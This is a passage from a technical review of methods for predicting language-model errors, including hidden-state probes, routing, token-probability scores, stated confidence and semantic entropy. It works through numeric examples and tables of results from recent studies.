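Difficulty might account for much more. The tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and the study has no baseline that uses the tier. If the tiers were equal in size and the model passed 80%, 35% and 10% of their tasks, respectively, a score based only on the tier would have an AUROC of 0.82. These pass rates are invented, but they give an overall rate close to the real one, and they show how well a probe could score without distinguishing between tasks within the same tier.

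The words in a prompt can also predict whether a model will fail. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier that used only those words, giving more weight to rare ones. On LiveCodeBench, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the word classifier. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word classifier did slightly better, with 0.83 against the probe's 0.81. The probes had a clearer advantage on maths.

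*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives an example of how such cues can mislead a probe. If a model makes many mistakes about history, the probe may learn to treat all history questions as risky. It will then predict failure on a question about Abraham Lincoln, even though the model reliably answers questions about him correctly. The shortcut raises the AUROC on a test set with the same mix of subjects, so only a test on different questions or a comparison with a suitable baseline will expose it.

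In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) had one model read the question and used its hidden states to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. With Qwen3.5-122B as the reader, the AUROC was 0.906 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.844 for GPT-5, both closed models. For open models, the reader's hidden states could predict success better than the answering model's own. This suggests that much of what probes detect is information about the question, plus whatever the training labels reveal about the answering model's strengths.

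This makes it possible to predict a closed model's failures without access to its internal state, using an open model run alongside it and graded answers from the closed model. In a newer pool of nine models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, predictors trained on hidden states averaged an AUROC of 0.882, compared with 0.807 for the best predictor based on text embeddings.

Both figures are probably higher because the questions mixed a broad knowledge test with the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. A predictor can separate many successes from failures just by recognizing which test a question came from. An embedding of the question can do that too, so the gap of 0.075 is better evidence than the 0.882 of what the hidden states add.

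### Asking the model whether it can answer

Probes need marked answers. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, set out a method that doesn't. The software wraps the question in an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether the model can answer it accurately. The model never writes the reply. The software takes the logits for the two words at the last position and computes

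P(Yes) = exp(z(Yes)) / (exp(z(Yes)) + exp(z(No))).

If the logits for "Yes" and "No" are 3 and 2, P(Yes) is 0.73. The question is about the model's ability in general, while the related score P(True) is about a particular answer.

A model normally computes logits only from its last layer, but the same final step also works on the hidden state of any earlier layer. The software can therefore get a P(Yes) for every layer l and token position n. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues found that the value that best separated right from wrong answers was often not the one at the last layer and last token. Finding the best spot requires marked answers, however, which they wanted to avoid. Their score, Internal Confidence, is instead a weighted average centred on the last layer and last token:

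IC = Σ(n) Σ(l) w(n, l) × P(Yes at token n, layer l).

The weights fall off quickly with distance from the centre. A layer d layers from the centre has a weight proportional to exp(−αd²), with α set to 1, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The same rule applies to tokens, and the weight of a cell is its layer weight multiplied by its token weight.

The weights are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 for distances of 0, 1 and 2. If P(Yes) at the last token is 0.8 in the last layer, 0.6 in the one before and 0.5 in the one before that, the weighted average for that token is 0.74. If the two previous tokens average 0.6 and 0.5, the Internal Confidence is 0.72 × 0.74 + 0.27 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70. About 97% of the total weight falls on the last two layers at the last two tokens. In its standard form, the method therefore barely uses the middle layers, where Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found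 the best signal in several models.

Chen and colleagues tested three models on TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions), and GSM8K. The table gives AUROCs for P(Yes) at the last layer and last token, and for Internal Confidence (IC).

| Model | TriviaQA, P(Yes) | TriviaQA, IC | SciQ, P(Yes) | SciQ, IC | GSM8K, P(Yes) | GSM8K, IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.649 | 0.647 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.533 | 0.539 |
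| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.554 | 0.687 | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.526 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.678 | 0.719 | 0.600 | 0.626 | 0.550 | 0.668 |

Averaging helped the two larger models on TriviaQA and GSM8K, but not the smallest. Even the best figure is modest. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the trained probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.687 in this study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and marking rules, but training on a few hundred marked answers appears to help.

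Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler method on GSM8K, which doesn't ask the model anything about its abilities. They added up the surprisal of the question's tokens, a measure of how improbable each token was under the model. This total had an AUROC of 0.636 for Phi, 0.661 for Llama and 0.664 for Qwen, about as good as Internal Confidence for the larger models and much better for Phi. The total tends to grow with the length of the question, so it may work partly because longer problems are harder.

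Results on harder factual questions were weaker still. On SimpleQA, the AUROC of Internal Confidence was 0.612 for Phi, 0.556 for Llama and 0.560 for Qwen. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, P(Yes) scored between 0.40 and 0.43. A value below 0.5 means that the models were more confident on the questions they got wrong, as one might expect if they had learned the misconceptions. To get Internal Confidence above 0.5, Chen and colleagues moved its centre to earlier layers, which they chose using 100 marked questions. This raised its score to between 0.56 and 0.63, but the method was no longer free of training.

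Internal Confidence values are also unreliable as probabilities. On TriviaQA, their calibration error was 0.25 for Llama and 0.27 for Qwen. Using a plain average over layers and tokens instead reduced Qwen's calibration error to 0.04 but also lowered the AUROC.

Internal Confidence's main advantage is speed. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-14B, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while a score based on the probability of the finished answer took 25 seconds and was slightly more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.685 against 0.668. Using the answer improved accuracy more on short factual questions. The best methods that did so reached AUROCs of 0.781 on TriviaQA and 0.715 on SciQ, compared with 0.719 and 0.626 for Internal Confidence. Computing the probability of the finished answer also took less time on TriviaQA than on GSM8K, at 2.5 seconds.

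### Choosing a model or a search before answering

A score that arrives before the answer can decide who should answer. In routing, the software predicts how likely each of several models is to succeed and picks one. Lugoloobi and colleagues choose the model with the highest value of

predicted probability of success − λ × cost,

where cost runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much the operator cares about it. Suppose that λ is 0.2, a small model costs 0.1 and a large one costs 1. If their predicted chances are 0.80 and 0.90, the small model wins by 0.78 to 0.70. If the small model's chance falls to 0.50, the large one wins by 0.70 to 0.48.

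They tried this on MATH with a pool of two small models and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. High effort on every problem solved 92.0% and cost $40. With the router, the pool solved 92.1% for about $12.60, roughly 70% less. However, medium effort on every problem, without a router, solved 91.4% for $11.80.

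On GSM8K, a small specialist maths model solved 94.5% of the problems by itself, and the router matched that at a slightly higher cost. The router's clearest benefit was on AIME 2025, a hard competition set, where it matched the 93.3% solved with high effort at about two-thirds of the cost. Medium effort alone solved 83.3%, but the set has only 30 problems, so the ten-point difference is three problems.

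With the larger pools of models that Varshney and colleagues tested, the best router cost 74% less than always using the most expensive model. It also closed 46% of the accuracy gap between the best single model and an ideal router that picks a successful model whenever one exists. Reading the question with the extra model added less than 1% to the bill. But a large advantage in AUROC can lead to only a small gain in routing accuracy. In the pool with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, choosing the model with the highest predicted chance of success gave 83.4% accuracy with hidden states and 83.0% with text embeddings. When at least one of the nine models can answer a question correctly, the router's first choice often can too, in which case a better forecast doesn't improve accuracy.

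Costs are hard to predict when models reason at length. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) found that a single model wrote 11 to 121 times as many tokens on its long LiveCodeBench problems as on its short ones. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, read each question, and trained linear probes on its hidden states to predict whether each of five candidate models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, would succeed and how long its answer would be. Compared with a router that assumed a typical length for each candidate, routing with these predictions saved 9% to 33% of the cost at equal accuracy on eight of nine benchmarks, and nothing on the ninth. Much of the saving depended on having a cheap model that could solve a good share of the problems. Without GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, the saving on LiveCodeBench fell from 28% to 7%.

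On most of the maths and code benchmarks, Milios and Pal could predict answer length almost as well from the predicted chance of success, because harder problems need longer answers. They could not do this on knowledge questions, which may be hard because the model lacks a fact that writing more doesn't supply.

When a model lacks a fact, a search is often the better remedy. Chen and colleagues let Phi-3-mini answer TriviaQA questions from memory when its Internal Confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise gave it search results. At some thresholds, this avoided some searches with no loss of accuracy. They also passed low-confidence questions to Llama-3.1-8B, with a similar result. In both cases, the uncertainty estimate still uses only the question, because the search or the second model is used after the score is computed.

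A model can also learn to decide for itself whether to search or answer. *Retrieval as Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes one special token to request a search and another to begin its answer. Its hidden states at the last prompt token form two distinct clusters, depending on which token it writes next. The decision can therefore be detected before the model writes anything, but the clusters don't indicate whether it was right.

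### What the model has yet to work out

A score computed from the question alone is the same whether the model then answers correctly or incorrectly, which limits how well it can predict failure. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the other half. A score that separated the two groups perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.74. If the model had a 70% chance on every question, no score computed before the answer could have an AUROC above 0.5.

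Failure is also harder to predict when the model reasons at length, because the probe reads its internal state before the reasoning begins. As it writes out its working, the model can build on earlier steps, try another approach or notice a mistake. After several thousand tokens, it may be able to solve a problem that looked too hard at the start. The remaining errors may come from mistakes partway through the reasoning, which are hard to predict from the question.

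GPT-OSS-20B is useful for testing this because the same model can answer with more or less reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes for each reasoning level. The averages in the table cover MATH, GSM8K and AIME.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy on MATH | Linear probe, average AUROC | On MATH | On GSM8K | On AIME | Non-linear probe, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
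| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The linear probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as accuracy rose. A non-linear probe, a small neural network, recovered much of the loss at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still present at high effort but no longer lies along a single direction.

Both findings look less certain when each benchmark is considered separately. The linear probe's AUROC did not fall on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems. It fell most on AIME, which has 30. The model at high effort gets 93% to 96% of those right, so the AUROC depends on one or two errors. The non-linear probe's recovery also comes entirely from AIME, where it scored 0.86. On MATH and GSM8K, it did worse than the linear probe.

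The AMC problems are better evidence for the decline because the test set has 2,975 of them. As effort increased, the model's accuracy rose from 60% to 84%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.74 and then 0.69. The correlation between the linear probe's predictions and the model's success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40. The non-linear probe didn't help on these problems, and its correlation at high effort was 0.11.

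At higher reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find hard, including ones it solved reliably. The length of its reasoning therefore indicated how hard a problem was for people more than how likely the model was to get it wrong.

Measuring a model's internal state shortly after it starts to reason may reveal some of what the question alone can't. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. The model answered 1,164 synthetic logic questions, and the probes used the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

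Kirin's baseline used token probabilities and simple facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, and had an AUROC of 0.681. Adding the hidden state at the end of the question raised this to 0.709, and adding the hidden states from the first 48 tokens raised it to 0.758. The hidden state before the answer therefore added little information beyond the question's difficulty, at least for this model and task.

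Question difficulty can't explain differences between two answers to the same question. Among 73 such pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, the probe on the early reasoning scored the right answer higher in 74%. A score based on the question alone would have tied every time. The probe seems to have detected answers that were about to reach a conclusion too soon, since it did well mainly on pairs where the wrong answer finished first. On GSM8K, the figure was 53%, too close to chance to show whether the effect exists there.

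Hidden states may not be necessary for this. On the logic questions, a simple classifier that used only the text of the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs.

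## Signals in a single answer

If the interface returns token probabilities, software can turn those from one ordinary answer into an uncertainty score with almost no extra computation. Software that receives only text can still prompt the model to state its confidence.

### Sequence probability, length and entropy

Suppose an assistant answers the question about the Forth Bridge with "March 1890", written as three tokens. The table gives invented probabilities for the tokens it chose and the alternatives. The last column is the token entropy, −Σ p ln p over the possible tokens at that position.

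| Position | Chosen token | Alternatives | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "March", 0.5 | "The", 0.3; "In", 0.2 | 1.03 |
| 2 | "18", 0.9 | "19", 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | "90", 0.8 | "83", 0.1; "89", 0.1 | 0.64 |

The sequence probability is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. Its negative logarithm, −ln 0.36 = 1.02, is used as an uncertainty score because it grows as the answer becomes less probable. The length-normalised score of an answer with n tokens is the nth root of the sequence probability, here 0.36^(1/3) = 0.71. The average token entropy is 0.66.

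All three scores combine uncertainty about the date with uncertainty about the wording. The entropy is highest at the first token, where the alternatives are other ways to begin the same answer. If the assistant had started with "18", the sequence probability would have doubled to 0.72, although the model would have been no more certain of the year.

Long answers also look doubtful, because every extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below 1. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a sequence probability of 0.36, the same as "March 1890". Normalising for length removes this penalty, but one doubtful word then barely lowers the score if the other words are easy to predict. If 19 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the last two digits of the year have 0.2, the length-normalised score is 0.91. "March 1890" scores only 0.71, although the model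 gave those digits 0.8.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, compared sequence probability with and without length normalisation on three sets of short questions, using five open models with 2 to 40 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.715 without normalisation and 0.646 with it. But normalisation helped slightly for Gemma-7B on all three sets, so neither version is always better.

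The performance of token entropy varies just as much. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, an entropy score for the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.765 for Qwen3.5-4B on emrQA, a set of questions about medical records. For Gemma4-4B on NewsQA, the AUROC was 0.462, slightly worse than guessing. Some methods give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer, but they need another model to find those tokens.

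### Approximating entropy from the most probable answers

The probability of one answer doesn't show how the rest is distributed. If "1890" has a probability of 0.5, the other half could all belong to 1883 or be spread over dozens of years. Predictive entropy captures the difference:

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y),

where the sum runs over every answer y the model could give. Nobody can list all of these, so Nguyen and colleagues use only the K most probable ones, with probabilities p(1) to p(K) in descending order. Any other answer has a probability of at most p(K), so its −ln p is at least −ln p(K). This gives a lower bound on the entropy, which they call PRO:

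PRO = −Σ p(i) ln p(i) − (1 − Σ p(i)) ln p(K),

with both sums running from 1 to K.

Suppose the three most probable answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With K = 1, the bound is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, the negative logarithm of the sequence probability. It rises to 0.95 with K = 2 and 1.17 with K = 3. Only the K = 1 bound is a signal from a single answer. For larger K, the system has to generate several candidates, and Nguyen and colleagues generated ten for each question.

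They choose K separately for each question by keeping the answers whose probability is at least α. In the example, an α of 0.2 keeps two answers and an α of 0.4 keeps one. They set α for each model and question set using about 100 marked questions, and the best values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90. When no marked questions are available, they recommend 0.4. At most two different answers can pass at 0.4, and only one can above 0.5.

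PRO had the highest AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and question set. Its average was 0.739, compared with 0.715 for sequence probability and 0.618 for semantic entropy. However, two-thirds of the gain over sequence probability came from one model, Llama2-13B, on two of the sets. For Falcon-40B on TriviaQA and SciQ, PRO and sequence probability had identical AUROCs.

The gain also depends on how strictly answers are marked. For Gemma-7B on SciQ, PRO beat sequence probability by 0.031 when an answer needed a word overlap of 0.1 with the reference to count as correct, but by only 0.009 when it needed an overlap of 0.5. Ten generations and 100 marked questions are a lot to require for such a small improvement.

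Part of the improvement may come from repeated answers. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, Gemma-7B is asked to name the sixth president of the United States, and "John Quincy Adams" appears three times among the ten candidates, each time with a probability of 0.455. PRO counts all three, so the probabilities add up to more than 1 and the score is 0.40. If each distinct answer were counted once, the score would be 1.36. Repeats lower the score, so PRO measures agreement among the candidates as well as their probabilities.

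### Logit Magnitude and partial answers

Every score so far starts from probabilities. Zhu and colleagues' method, Logit Magnitude, also uses the size of the logits, which softmax discards. At each token, the software takes a fixed number of the largest logits, replaces any negative ones with zero, and computes

u = √(Σ z²),

where z stands for each of these logits. Logits of 12 and 10 give u = 15.6, and logits of 3 and 1 give u = 3.2, although the probabilities are the same.

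The software scores an answer by averaging only the M highest values of u, so that routine words don't dilute the result. On CoQA with Qwen3.5-4B, averaging the three highest values gave an AUROC of 0.79, while averaging all of them gave 0.70. On emrQA, averaging 20 to 50 values worked best, possibly because uncertainty about medical records is spread over more terms.

The software can also stop before the answer is complete. It keeps a list of the M highest token scores so far and stops once W tokens in a row leave the list unchanged. Suppose M is 2, W is 3, and the first six tokens score 60, 75, 70, 62, 64 and 61. After the third token, the list holds 75 and 70. The next three tokens don't change it, so the software stops at the sixth and returns the list's average, 72.5. When there are no marked questions for tuning these settings, Zhu and colleagues suggest an M of 5 or 10 and a W of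 about twice M.

| Model and question set | AUROC, partial answer | AUROC, full answer | Tokens, partial | Tokens, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, NewsQA | 0.750 | 0.751 | 11.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, emrQA | 0.770 | 0.775 | 38.2 | 43.3 |
| Gemma4-4B, CoQA | 0.730 | 0.733 | 15.0 | 17.4 |
| Gemma4-4B, NewsQA | 0.699 | 0.704 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Gemma4-4B, emrQA | 0.740 | 0.775 | 17.8 | 21.5 |

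Stopping early usually had little effect on accuracy, but it saved only 12% to 25% of the tokens in these tests, because the answers were short and the rule has to wait for W tokens before it can stop. If the system is going to show the answer to the user, it must generate the remaining tokens anyway, so stopping early saves tokens only when the system abandons the answer. The saving could be larger for long answers, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

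### Whether large logits mean confidence or error

A high Logit Magnitude means the answer is more likely to be wrong, which is surprising because a large logit looks like strong support for a token. Zhu and colleagues argue that tokens with large logits have the most influence on the answer, so their reliability matters most. This justifies looking at those tokens, but it doesn't explain why larger values should go with errors.

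The evidence for the direction is empirical. On emrQA, Zhu and colleagues compared the 10% of answers closest to the reference with the 10% furthest from it. For Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, the worst answers had larger logits. For Llama3-3B, the two groups had nearly the same logits. On the same question set, Logit Magnitude had an AUROC of 0.651 for the larger Llama3-8B, compared with 0.742 for a rival score based on token probabilities.

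Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, read logits the other way, as evidence for an answer. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty at a token is

EU = K / Σ(z + 1),

where the sum runs over the K largest logits, so larger logits mean less uncertainty. They give an example in which this fails. Asked who the president of the United States is, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when it was trained, and the first token had a logit of 30.62. When the prompt also said that one "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model named him instead, with a logit of 45.28 for the first token.

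Calculated from the five logits that Zhou and colleagues list for each prompt, EU falls from 0.045 to 0.033, so the false answer looks more certain. Logit Magnitude rises from 52 to 70, which would correctly mark the false answer as more doubtful. But one example isn't enough to establish which direction is right.

In a larger test, Zhou and colleagues gave three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters passages that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to include plausible errors. They looked at questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly incorrectly with a misleading one. Epistemic uncertainty held steady or fell when the misleading passage made the answers wrong. It also fell when a correct passage turned wrong answers into right ones. Both kinds of passage can therefore increase the logits, so a score that treats large logits as a warning could also flag the corrected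 answers.

A false claim in the user's question can have the same effect, even when the system adds no passage of its own. Before using a score based on logit size, developers should check its direction on marked answers from the model they intend to deploy. If they get the direction wrong, an AUROC of 0.79 becomes 0.21.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A typical prompt for stated confidence asks for an answer and then a number from 0 to 100 for how likely that answer is to be correct. The software extracts the number and subtracts it from 100 to get an uncertainty score.

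P(True) uses a second prompt, which contains the question, the model's own answer, and a request to judge whether that answer is true or false. The software then converts the logits of the two words into a probability, as with P(Yes). This requires another pass through the model and access to token probabilities or logits, but no further text generation. The probability is continuous, so two answers rarely tie.

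In Zhou and colleagues' tests on trivia, misconceptions and maths, P(True) had a lower AUROC than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in six of nine comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.736 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.774 for the log-probability, and 0.631 for Gemma3-12B, compared with 0.806. On maths, P(True) did better for both models.

P(True) can also be worse than asking the model to state its confidence. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports that P(True) improved on stated confidence for other models but reduced a Gemini model's AUROC from 0.812 to 0.507. The Gemini model's stated confidence averaged 88.9%, while the other models averaged between 95% and 99%.

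### Why stated confidence bunches near the top

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 TriviaQA questions and told them to state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, the models stated 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, and two models never went below 50%.

When a model gives most answers the same confidence score, the score can't rank those answers. Suppose a model states either 95% or 60%, and uses the lower score for 10% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is only 0.535, even though answers with the lower score are more likely to be wrong. In Cacioli's study, the AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Rescaling the scores can't separate tied answers, though comparing each answer with distractors might.

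Models may have information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained linear probes on three open models. The direction in the hidden states that tracked accuracy was at right angles to the one that tracked stated confidence, so a model's internal estimate could change without changing the number it reports. When they adjusted the stated-confidence signal to match the accuracy signal, calibration improved substantially.

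Training on human preferences is another possible cause, since it can distort a model's probabilities. It can't be the whole explanation, because the later stages of training can also improve a model's confidence estimates. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared Qwen3 models before and after instruction and preference training. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.624 to 0.704 and the calibration error fell from 0.335 to 0.266.

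The prompt matters too, but changing the format can cause new problems. When Cacioli replaced percentages with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five of the seven models fell below 5% accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that when the prompt was reworded, Mistral-7B-Instruct almost never stated its confidence in a readable form on three of five question sets.

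The same study compared two confidence scores for the same answers from Gemma-3-4B, which got 15.7% of them right. The calibration error was 0.497 for token probability and 0.783 for stated confidence. If both scores were too high throughout, these errors correspond to an average confidence of about 0.65 for token probability and 0.94 for stated confidence. Token probability was badly overconfident, but it still reflected some uncertainty that stated confidence did not.

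### Three signals from the same response

Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They asked each model for a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to use hedging words if it was unsure. From the same response they computed three scores: the length-normalised token probability, the stated confidence, and a score for hedging words such as "probably" or "might". A separate model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored the hedging after the stated confidence was removed.

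| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% | 0.539 | 0.599 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 0.646 | 0.706 | 0.728 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Grok-3-beta | 77.4% | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7% | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 84.1% | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.726 |

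Hedging had the best average AUROC and calibration over the 80 models, partly because small models often ignored the required format or gave muddled responses. The judging model scored these responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong. For Qwen3-0.6B, the hedging score therefore reflected failures to follow instructions as well as doubt. Among the stronger models in the table, stated confidence did about as well as hedging.

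The comparison probably also understates how well token probability works. The score averages over the whole response, including the explanation, so the token that gives the answer has little weight. The software dropped an average of 17% of responses because it couldn't extract an answer or a confidence from them. A deployed system would still have to handle those responses.

Turning on reasoning improved all three scores for Qwen3-32B, and it improved token probability the most. It also helped smaller models. For Qwen3-4B, it raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.654 to 0.808 and that of stated confidence from 0.691 to 0.783.

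Tao and colleagues also credit reasoning with improving calibration. The calibration error of Qwen3-4B's stated confidence fell from 0.370 to 0.165, but its accuracy also rose from 53% to 77%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose slightly, from about 0.90 to 0.93, so the improvement came from fewer mistakes rather than lower stated confidence.

### Stated confidence in models of 2026

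Some newer models' stated confidence is not bunched near the top of the scale. For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli asked 33 models up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.769 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 0.765 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.649 for GPT-5.4 and 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model.

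A model's AUROC can rise because the model becomes less confident in its errors or because it stops making the errors it was most confident in. Cacioli separated these two causes by checking how a newer model answered questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, the AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. The newer model corrected 35% of these errors, and average confidence in the remaining errors fell from 89 to 81.

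The AUROC rose even more between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, from 0.565 to 0.771, but mainly because the newer model corrected 83% of the older model's confident errors. On the questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was still 91, so its confidence gives users little warning of the remaining errors.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidence, and its answers were right more often when it stated a higher number. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly stated either about 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, or 80% to 100%. Their Brier scores were 0.103 and 0.367. Always guessing with 25% confidence would give 0.1875, so Flash-Lite's numbers were worse than admitting complete ignorance.

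A quarter of these questions were about facts that no model could be expected to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models are likely to report low confidence on such questions, so their confidence may vary less in ordinary use. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Some of the improvement may only reflect more correct answers.

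An average stated confidence near 100% may match one model's accuracy but exceed another's. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and got 97.1% of the answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated almost the same average, 97.8%, but got only 84.3% right. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but stated a lower average confidence, 89.3%.

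Results for one model also vary widely between tasks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports three sets of results in which the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was 0.851, 0.696 and 0.670. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the values were 0.809, 0.659 and 0.748. In the first set, stated confidence had a higher AUROC for both models than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.749 for Claude and 0.734 for Gemini), which also takes more compute.

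Stated confidence was a weaker signal on maths problems. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports average AUROCs over three sets of problems of 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Research mathematics is a harder test because nobody knows the answers in advance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It stated a probability of success for each, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its forecasts ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.714. The model had already left out conjectures it gave less than a 50% chance, which made it harder to distinguish successes from failures among the rest.

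## Agreement among repeated answers to the same question

A single answer doesn't show what answer the model would generate on another try, so a system can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This works with closed models because it needs only the text of the answers, but each extra answer requires the model to run again.

### Turning ten answers into one score

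Suppose a user asks, "Who first recorded 'Sound of Silence'?" (adapted from *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* by Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025). The system sends the question to the model ten times, in separate conversations. In this invented sample, six answers name the duo Simon & Garfunkel, three name the singer Dami Im and one names the rock band Disturbed.

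The simplest confidence score is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one, here 0.6. It comes from self-consistency, which samples several answers and returns the most common one to improve accuracy. Shi and colleagues tested this share as a confidence score for Llama-2-70B on questions about short stories. The model got 31.6% of all the questions right, but 52.0% of the half with the highest shares. On the half where the model stated the highest confidence, it got 30.5% right, no better than on all the questions.

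A 6–4 split and a 6–1–1–1–1 split would both give 0.6, but semantic entropy distinguishes them because it uses the shares of all the answers. The software groups the answers by meaning and computes

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is a group's share of the answers and the sum runs over the groups. For the song,

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.898 nats.

Entropy in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning and ln 10, or 2.303, when all ten have different meanings. A 6–4 split gives 0.673, and a 6–1–1–1–1 split gives 1.228.

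Grouping matters because a model can word the same answer in many ways. If all ten answers named Simon & Garfunkel but each was worded differently, comparing their exact text would give an entropy of 2.303. The standard account of semantic entropy is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024). They put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. They used another language model, GPT-3.5, to judge entailment. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

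This rule can be too strict. When Llama-2-70B was asked when a television service launched, some of its answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The year doesn't entail the full date, so the software put the answers in separate groups, which made the model look uncertain.

### Semantic entropy in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five question sets, which included trivia, biology and school maths. They withheld any source passages, so the models had to answer from memory. For each question, they drew ten answers at a temperature of 1 to compute the entropy, and one at 0.1 to mark as right or wrong. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a low value makes the most probable tokens even more likely.

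Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. The classifier got worse when its training and test questions came from different sets, while semantic entropy needs no training. Counting the answers in each group worked about as well as weighting them by their token probabilities.

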